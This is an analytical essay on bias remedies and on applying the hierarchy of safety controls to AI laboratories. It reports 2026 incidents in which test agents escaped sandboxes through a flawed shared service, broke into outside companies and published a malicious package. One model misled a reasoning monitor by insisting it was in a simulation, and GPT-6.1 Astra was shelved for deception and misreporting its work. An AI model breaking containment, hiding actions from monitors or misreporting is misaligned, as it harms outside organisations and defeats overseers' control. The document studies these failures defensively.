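A fair comparison of training and redesign would give similar people the same decision, train some of them and redesign the decision for others. Fasolo and colleagues found no such study among 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two tested training, warnings or feedback, 62 tested redesigns, and 6 tested both together. The review included only journals with above-average influence and left out decisions in which the best option depends on personal taste, so direct comparisons may exist elsewhere. Safety researchers, by contrast, had at least a handful of direct comparisons.

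About 72 per cent of the training experiments took place in a laboratory, compared with 39 per cent of the redesign experiments. None of the redesign studies checked whether the effect lasted in an organisation. It could end if someone removed the new form or default, as a maintenance crew removed Kletz's insulation, though people usually assume the effect lasts because the form or default stays in place.

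Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, came closer to an answer for one kind of error, the influence of stereotypes about race, sex or age. They reviewed 38 studies in which professionals, or people playing that role, made decisions about other people, such as whom to hire or how to treat a patient. They found what they call a strong effect in 14 of the 18 studies that changed the decision process and in 7 of the 18 that tried to change the decision maker. The other 2 studies combined the approaches.

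This order matches the safety ranking. If the 36 studies were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 25. But "strong" here means that bias fell across the whole sample, even if only slightly, so the count can't show that redesigns had larger effects.

The studies also weren't very independent. Seven of the 14 successes tested the same idea of grouping job candidates on the page by sex or ethnicity so that people spread their choices across the groups. If those seven count as one study, the comparison becomes 8 out of 12 against 7 out of 18, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

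Some of the successful redesigns had limited effects. In three studies, assessors had to shortlist six candidates instead of three. More women appeared on the lists, but the assessors' final choices did not change accordingly. Merla and colleagues counted at least two of these three studies among the effective redesigns.

In one nearly direct comparison of redesign and training, displaying the candidates in separate groups changed people's choices more than a short prompt that only told them the candidates' categories. The display therefore had an effect beyond that of the information alone. However, a prompt is the weakest form of training, so this result is little evidence about whether the display would work better than a good course.

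Other redesigns in the review look more like guards, because they restrict what the decision maker can do:

- Teachers who graded with a detailed set of criteria no longer marked pupils differently by race, as they otherwise did.
- Male assessors stopped favouring one sex when they had to fix the weight of each criterion before seeing the applications.
- A standard procedure for managing labour reduced caesarean rates among Black patients and improved their babies' health, without harming other patients.

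Training that tried to change people's automatic associations directly did worst, succeeding in one of four studies. Warning jurors about bias made them discuss it more but did not change the pattern of their verdicts, and sometimes made them overcorrect. Training did better when it gave people a routine and let them practise it. One police force gave officers about 12 hours of classroom teaching and simulator exercises with immediate feedback. Officers treated members of the public better, and complaints of discrimination fell over the next ten months.

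That police course, a form of training, and the labour procedure, a form of redesign, were the only two measures in the review with strong effects on professionals at work. Most of the remaining evidence comes from simplified tasks, and 84 per cent of the studies measured the outcome only once, immediately after the intervention.

In guidance published by the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), Merla, Gabbert and Scott advise practitioners to strengthen the decision process first and to add practical training. They point out that a change built into a form costs little and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motivation. This is a good reason to try redesign first even if the two approaches work equally well, and it may be a better reason than the count of strong effects.

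### Which errors suit which remedy

The evidence that training works is strongest for errors that break a simple rule, such as ignoring regression to the mean or letting sunk costs drive a decision. People can learn such a rule from easy cases, get clear feedback on whether they applied it, and later recognise where it applies in unfamiliar settings. The evidence is much weaker for automatic stereotypes, and nobody has measured training's effect on anchoring well enough to say whether it works.

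Redesign is better suited to decisions that an organisation makes repeatedly in the same form, such as shortlisting, grading and routine treatment, where someone can find out what causes the error. Fasolo and colleagues similarly hypothesise that redesign fits stable decisions with a known best option and that training fits complex or uncertain ones, but none of their 100 studies tested this. They also expect redesign to do better where staff turnover is high. If 30 per cent of employees leave every year, only 49 per cent of those who took a course are still there two years later, while a redesigned grading form applies to newcomers too.

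Training that slightly reduces bias in many kinds of decision can prevent more biased decisions than a redesign that greatly reduces it in one. If a company makes 1,000 biased decisions a year, 50 of them in shortlisting, a new shortlisting form that prevents 40 of those 50 removes 4 per cent of the total. A course that prevents one in ten biased decisions across the company removes 100, or 10 per cent. The company would do best with both, provided the course's effect carries over to the other 950 decisions. The only good evidence so far that it does is the racing exercise in Paris.

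The case for redesign is therefore weaker for debiasing than for machine guards. A guard stops the hand whatever the operator believes, and an engineer can check the mechanism without a trial. A default or a new layout works through the person's reaction to it, so someone has to measure that reaction. A redesign can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In the studies of job candidates, people chose minority candidates more often when the page grouped the majority and listed the minority individually, and less often when the page did the opposite. Training is also a stronger alternative here, because a good course on reasoning has better support than safety training alone had in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues.

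Withholding information is the exception, as elimination is for physical hazards, because an assessor can't be swayed by a photograph they never see. It still takes a trial to find out whether the photograph was causing harm. Merla and colleagues include a study in which senior doctors screened applicants for training posts with identifying details removed. Their decisions did not differ from those of doctors who saw the full applications, so there was no bias for the redaction to remove.

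Researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply by repeating the racing exercise with four groups: one with no help, one trained with the game, one given a single combined graph, and one given both. If 45 per cent of students raced after seeing the combined graph, compared with 59 per cent after the game, about 200 students in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

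## Sorting the safeguards of an AI laboratory

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer often tests how well it can break into computers. The model runs as an agent, meaning that software connects it to tools such as a command line and it takes many steps without a person approving each one. If the agent can reach computers outside the test, it may attack those too. A laboratory can list and sort its safeguards against this hazard much as the owner of the chemical tank did.

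In 2026, agents from several developers attacked outside computers during such tests. Most of what is known comes from the companies responsible, but their accounts are detailed enough to show what kind of safeguard failed.

### Options for one test

Developers run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. To measure everything the model can do, they usually switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks. With the filters off, most of the protection comes from the sandbox.

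| Option | Closest level | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't run the test | Elimination | Stop another team from running it |
| Simulate every service the agent can reach | Substitution | Build the simulation and keep it realistic |
| Give the sandbox no network route out | Engineering, passive | Stop anyone from adding a route, even an indirect one |
| Let the agent use a few filtered services | Engineering, active | Find flaws in them before the agent does |
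| Block suspicious actions automatically and end the run | Engineering, active | Test and update the software |
| Alert someone who can stop the run | Administrative | Notice, understand and act, every time |
| Review the configuration | Administrative | Check it correctly before every test |
| Instruct staff in safe testing | Administrative | Remember and follow the instructions |
| Tell the agent what is out of bounds | Administrative, loosely | Write the limits into every prompt |

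The last four options work only if a person acts correctly each time. The others need people to build and maintain them, but nobody has to make the right decision during a particular run.

Instructions that tell an agent what is out of bounds are hard to classify because the agent is both the hazard and the one that has to follow them. A sign beside a saw affects only the people who read it, whereas an agent processes its prompt and often complies. With this safeguard, the laboratory depends on a person to write the limits and on the agent to keep to them.

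Skipping the test removes the hazard, but developers use the results to decide what safeguards a released model needs. A laboratory that doesn't test may therefore pass the risk on to the public, as the tank's owner would by bringing in the liquid by road.

Simulated services avoid this problem only if the simulation is good enough. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for leading developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives this concern some support. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and tried two newer models in it. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

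### What AI researchers have taken from safety engineering

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. This is narrower than the usual definition, which would count the capable agent itself as the hazard. By her definition, the hazard would be a working route from the sandbox to someone else's computer, even if no agent had used it yet. This definition is useful to a laboratory because its engineers can redesign the system to remove the route, whereas removing the agent's ability to attack would defeat the purpose of the test.

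Another lesson is that operators' errors come from the environment they work in, so reducing errors means changing that environment. Dobbe also says that any person or machine controlling a system needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to affect the system, feedback about its state, and a correct model of how it behaves.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of hazard analysis from the same tradition. An analyst names the losses to prevent and the states that could cause them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and then looks for ways that control could fail. The paper adds prompts about AI to help analysts find causes they might otherwise miss.

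They analyzed only a simple control system and left for later any system with several AI agents, so they don't yet cover agents that cooperate, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They also don't ask whether anyone should train or deploy the AI system at all. An analyst who used only this method could therefore skip the top of the ranking.

The ranking is more visible in work on safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tell developers to eliminate hazards where they can and then reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain. This approach has two steps instead of the hierarchy's five, and a sealed network and a sentence in a prompt would both fall under the second. A laboratory would still need the rest of the ranking to choose between them.

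Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for AI deal mostly with the decision to release a model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash when tested. The incidents of 2026 support this objection, because they all happened during testing. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July, so a safety case limited to release would not have covered it.

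### Barriers that agents overcame, and barriers left open

OpenAI had isolated its agents in sandboxes, but they overcame the isolation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service that the sandboxes could still reach. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

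In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct internet access was not enough while the sandboxes could reach shared services. The sandbox had an indirect route out, guarded by software, so the laboratory was relying on an active safeguard. It looked like a passive one because, on a diagram, the sandbox would have appeared to have no route out.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left internet access open in tests that should have been sealed, so the models had no barrier to overcome. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Models gained access to the systems of three organisations. In what Anthropic considers the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos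 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed before the registry's own security software removed it.

The nearest thing to protective equipment in these cases was the victims' own security, and a laboratory can't count on that. Neither Anthropic nor the first two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusions. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

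Other customers of Irregular had similar problems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists Meta and OpenAI alongside Anthropic. Meta has confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta hasn't named. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed a further report that the model altered that company's systems. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of its own case, in which a model attacked a real website that happened to share a name with the fictional target. The Record reports that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

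In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately left out the barrier and gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and this is probably right, because those models used a connection that was already open. The same advice would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose isolation had a flaw that nobody knew about.

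### The people behind the barriers

OpenAI had a chance to intervene two weeks before the breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in a security test. The agents were also using the supporting service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

In Dobbe's terms, the staff had feedback and could act, but they had the wrong model of what was happening. Their mistake is understandable, since agents in a security test are supposed to do suspicious things. On 5 July, after the service failed under the load, OpenAI found signs of a serious compromise and took the service offline. It fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found a different flaw within days. Stopping the June test might therefore not have prevented the breach,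 though it would have given OpenAI more time to investigate.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so their assignment did not include the decision of 27 June.

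Anthropic found a similar weakness in how it checks training tasks. Automated monitors flagged some tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and left the tasks in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes a plan to make such flags harder to dismiss.

Reviewers fall into this habit because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches every real incident but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next alarm, even if it is real.

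A monitor can avoid much of this by looking for something that should never happen, such as traffic to the public internet from a sealed test. An alarm on that traffic should produce far fewer false alarms than one that looks for suspicious behaviour, because attacks are normal in a security test. It would be much less useful in a test that needs internet access, which is another drawback of the realism that Irregular wants.

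Irregular's check of fictional company names also depended on people. Staff looked for real companies with the same name and missed a little-known website. A new site can also appear after the check, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run. A better safeguard might be a domain name that nobody can register, such as one ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for this purpose. However, the agent might then recognise the target as fictional, making the test less realistic, and it could still reach another site if the network were open.

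### What the laboratories changed

The measures the two developers announced in August cover every part of the ranking except protective equipment. Some were already in place and others were still under development.

| Closest level | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removed the exploited service from the test environment; kept its internal version of the test switched off | Retired some shared internal services |
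| Making the hazard smaller | More training against out-of-bounds behaviour | The same; repairing training tasks that reward cheating; asking testers to confirm that tasks are solvable |
| Engineering, passive | Separate virtual machines for high-risk work; two independent layers of network isolation | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests; a default block on outgoing traffic |
| Engineering, active | Monitors on the agents' reasoning and actions; automatic shutdown if staff don't answer an alert (in development) | Software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
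| Administrative | Round-the-clock alerts; clearer rules on who may stop a test | Checks before each test; commitments from outside testers; explicit limits in prompts |

These measures are much stronger than those hospitals usually recommend after an incident, probably because these companies own the systems they need to change. But the announcements alone don't show that harm fell afterwards.

OpenAI's new alert procedure would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a clear reason to stop it. Staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The planned automatic shutdown would work even if nobody responded to the alert. It resembles the lawn mower whose blade disengages when the operator lets go of the handle.

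OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the June alert came even earlier, and staff let the test run. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends at least as much on the new rule about pausing as on the monitor.

Anthropic is likewise replacing a rule with a mechanism by building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. Its arrangements with outside testers still rely more on people. Testers should verify the isolation before every test and have to commit to a set of practices, but the incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside tester. A stronger safeguard would be software that tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and blocks the test if it succeeds.

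### Making the agent less likely to leave

Some of the changes reduce the agent's reasons to look for a way out. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss any given unsolved task as any given solved one. Part of this difference may be due to time, since agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in the messaging. Still, removing impossible tasks takes little effort and takes little away from the test, as long as the difficult but solvable ones stay in.

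Training may reduce the hazard in a similar way. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad training tasks can make an agent more dangerous, but weaker evidence that repairing them makes an agent safe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent.

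Instructions to the agent had a surprisingly large effect for a safeguard ranked so low. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's public products. OpenAI changed the software along with the instructions, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop.

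Even a hundredfold improvement may be too little when a laboratory runs a test thousands of times. If an agent leaves the permitted area with probability p in each run, the chance that it happens at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If better instructions reduce the chance of an incident in each run from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the expected number of incidents in 10,000 runs falls from 100 to 1, but the chance of at least one is still about 63 per cent. A sandbox that really has no route out protects every run, however many there are.

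The effect also varies between models, as the effect of needle training did between hospitals. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

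Instructions can also do harm if they are wrong. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. The company now wants to use the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead, which remains true and useful if someone has left the connection open.

### More layers or stronger ones

OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single safeguard is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent ones. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. Both companies now describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, the others should still hold.

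A laboratory can add layers of safeguards without becoming much safer. It can introduce a checklist, a warning and a training session, and report three new layers, while still having an open connection to the internet. Judging a laboratory by its number of layers encourages it to add the quickest measures, which tend to rank lowest in the hierarchy.

Weak layers are a particularly poor defence against an agent because it can keep trying. Suppose each of three layers stops 90 per cent of attempts, and a single stronger barrier stops 99.9 per cent. If the agent gets one attempt at each layer, the two designs are equally good, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If it gets 20 attempts at each layer, or at the single barrier, and keeps its progress, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, chance of getting through one weak layer and about a 68 per cent chance of getting through all three, but only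 about a 2 per cent chance of getting through the strong barrier.

Ending the run after the first blocked attempt, as Anthropic's new software does, would remove the extra attempts and make the two designs equal again. A laboratory with three leaky barriers might therefore gain more from ending runs this way than from adding a fourth barrier.

Layers are useful because nobody knows whether the strong barrier is as strong as it seems. OpenAI's engineers didn't know about the flaws in their supporting service until agents had used them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the strong barrier has such a flaw and won't stop the agent at all, and that otherwise the chance of escape is 2 per cent. The total chance of escape is then about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 12 per cent. Making the barrier ten times better against ordinary attempts reduces this only to about 10 per cent. Adding an independent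 safeguard that stops nine escapes in ten instead reduces it to about 1.2 per cent.

This is a good argument for a second layer, but the ranking is still necessary, because without the strong barrier the second safeguard would have to deal with every attempt on its own. A laboratory should therefore start with the highest-ranked option that still allows a useful test, then add safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

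An agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. When Anthropic tested whether its new safeguards would have caught its three main incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which examines the agent's written reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A log of network traffic records where the data went, regardless of the agent's explanation.

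## Which decisions to leave to AI researchers' judgement

A sandbox limits what an AI agent can do during a test, but someone still has to decide whether to train the model further, release it or stop. That person usually works for the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". If nothing requires developers to hold a model back, the decision depends on their judgement at the time.

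Companies and legislators have several ways to turn that willingness into a requirement. Someone can still waive each of them.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability | The company that wrote it |
| Required safety case | A written argument, with evidence, before training or release continues | The company, unless a regulator demands the document |
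| Embedded outside evaluators | Outsiders who check the safeguards from inside the company | The company, unless a law gives them access |
| Audit required by law | An outside check at fixed intervals | The legislature |

A researcher who disagrees with a threshold can't ignore it, but the company's leaders can change it. The first three arrangements therefore protect much better against one person's bad judgement than against the company's.

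### Thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

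The Critical threshold first mattered in August 2026. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements because it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after introducing new requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI planned to release Astra even though the model met the threshold.

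OpenAI did act on the threshold without waiting for proof of danger. But it also wrote the threshold, measured the model against it and decided which safeguards were enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that same month, because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. This is like letting the operator of the imaginary chemical tank move the mark that sets off the alarm. The operator might have good reasons, but the alarm would be less reassuring to the neighbours.

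Outsiders also have trouble checking the measurements. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that nobody held a developer accountable for rating a model as safer than it was. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its published figures, because they come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

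Unlike a threshold, a safety case requires the company to explain why its particular system is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues place them in a tradition of regulation that sets a goal and leaves engineers to argue how they will meet it. This approach suits a new technology because nobody has to know the right rule in advance. But it also lets a company write a persuasive document after it has made up its mind, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

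In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

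Several managers with vetoes will catch more dangerous runs than one, but the gain is smaller than it seems because they all rely on the same evidence, much as the tank's two safeguards shared a sensor. If each of three managers misses the danger in 30 per cent of dangerous runs, and half of those misses happen because the evidence contains no sign of it, the three together still miss about 15 per cent. Each extra veto also stops some safe runs. If each manager wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, the three together stop about 27 per cent of them. Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error, whereas a fourth manager would catch only a few more dangerous runs and would stop more safe ones.

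These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November OpenAI had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The reviewers' conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the company decides when that happens.

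### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models.

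This is a good argument for letting evaluators in, but access alone doesn't let them stop anything. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law Amodei proposed in November would include evaluators with "employee-like access", independent testing, and government authority to block unsafe models. An evaluator who reports to someone with that authority has much more influence than one who reports to the company.

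An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual outside audits of AI developers from 2028. A company can't waive that requirement by changing its own policy, though the legislature could repeal it and Congress could override state laws with a federal one. Amodei opposes a broad federal override, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September also provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary, so the companies have no legal duty to go through with the audit.

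The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company can pass by weakening the policy. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains, but neither state limits how fast models may improve. Annual audits are also slow compared with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned its successor for October. At that pace, a company would make about a dozen release decisions between audits, and an audit could improve later decisions but couldn't undo a bad release.

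### A pledge that its author withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, described levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

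Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

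Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost quotes. It argued that if it paused alone, it might fall behind less careful developers, which would also be bad for safety.

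These are serious reasons, and Anthropic rejected a worse option, which was to define the highest levels so that it could easily comply. It decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. A pledge that was easy to meet would have misled outsiders for longer than the open withdrawal did.

Still, the withdrawal shows that the pledge was an administrative control, which the people it was meant to restrain could rewrite. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though some outsiders understood the pledge as binding. Competitive pressure made a pause worth promising, but it also made the promise hard to keep.

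Laboratories' safety commitments have some value, although some critics concluded that they are worthless, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it put the safeguards for the policy's third level into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. GovAI stresses that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard. The policy worked when Anthropic could comply without too much difficulty, and the company withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest.

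In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must sometimes review a report, but Anthropic appoints them. A critical review could embarrass the company, which is some protection, especially if customers and employees read it.

Anthropic has since slowed down without the pledge. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

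So a company can pause without a rule requiring it to. But Anthropic chose both the date and the length of this pause, whereas under the old pledge a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the company had listed its shares and released two new frontier models earlier that month.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

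On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

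Judgement worked in this case. Researchers raised concerns, managers listened, and the company gave up a launch that was only weeks away, though no law required it to. A threshold based on what a model can do might have missed the problem, because the fault was in how the model behaved.

It was also a fairly easy case. Users don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so the safe decision was also good for business. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and hoped to reuse the base model for later versions. A harder test of its judgement would be a model that users love but that is dangerous to people who never use it.

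OpenAI's pause in training that September is closer to such a test. The company paused after a research model gained limited internet access, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also says it did not know whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. Outsiders can see these two decisions to stop, but not how often the company considered stopping and went ahead, so they can't tell how good its judgement usually is.

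### The case for structure

A structural safeguard is a technical or institutional arrangement that stays in place whatever an individual researcher decides. The strongest reason for wanting more of them is competition, as the companies themselves now say. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

Competition gives extra influence to whoever is least cautious. Suppose five laboratories consider the same dangerous step, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

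1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Each laboratory is right nine times in ten, but the public is safe only about six times in ten. A shared rule would avoid this drop in safety if it is at least as good as one laboratory's judgement.

Anthropic imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself but proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company calls its own wait an experiment, which may partly explain why it is so short. Still, we would expect a gap this wide if the company wants to go slower but competition limits how far it can do so alone.

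Financial interest would matter even without competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Even an honest company can have an incentive to take too much risk. Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion, and releasing a model now has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the public would want the delay. But if the company is worth $60 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so their expected loss from releasing the model is at most $0.6 billion. They would do better to release it, even if they estimated the risk perfectly.

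People who make these decisions also get little feedback on their mistakes. A clean record is weak evidence about rare, serious accidents, as it is at chemical plants. Managers may still trust their judgement more after each release that goes well.

The best reply is that rules also depend on judgement. Whoever writes the rule and decides whether a model complies may know less than the researchers and have interests of their own. In June 2026 the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. *What Should Be Done*, from a former White House staff member's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, complains that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. It predicts that officials would refuse every request until the government had a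 standard.

That is a strong objection to outside control without published requirements, but a weaker one to outside control in general, since a regulator can publish its requirements and let companies challenge them. Even then, a mistaken common rule does a kind of harm that individual mistakes do not, because every laboratory makes the same error at once.

### The case for judgement

Researchers have the best claim to make decisions about unfamiliar hazards. Anthropic left the later levels of its policy largely undefined because it could not specify safeguards for models several generations away. A legislator writing a detailed rule at the time would probably have done no better. The rule would also have been harder to correct, whereas researchers can change a test in an afternoon when a model does something new.

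AI researchers also know things that never reach a report. Someone who has watched a model for weeks may notice that its explanations no longer match its actions, before anyone has a way to measure the mismatch. If a company could stop a release only when a model failed a listed test, it would have to ignore such a warning.

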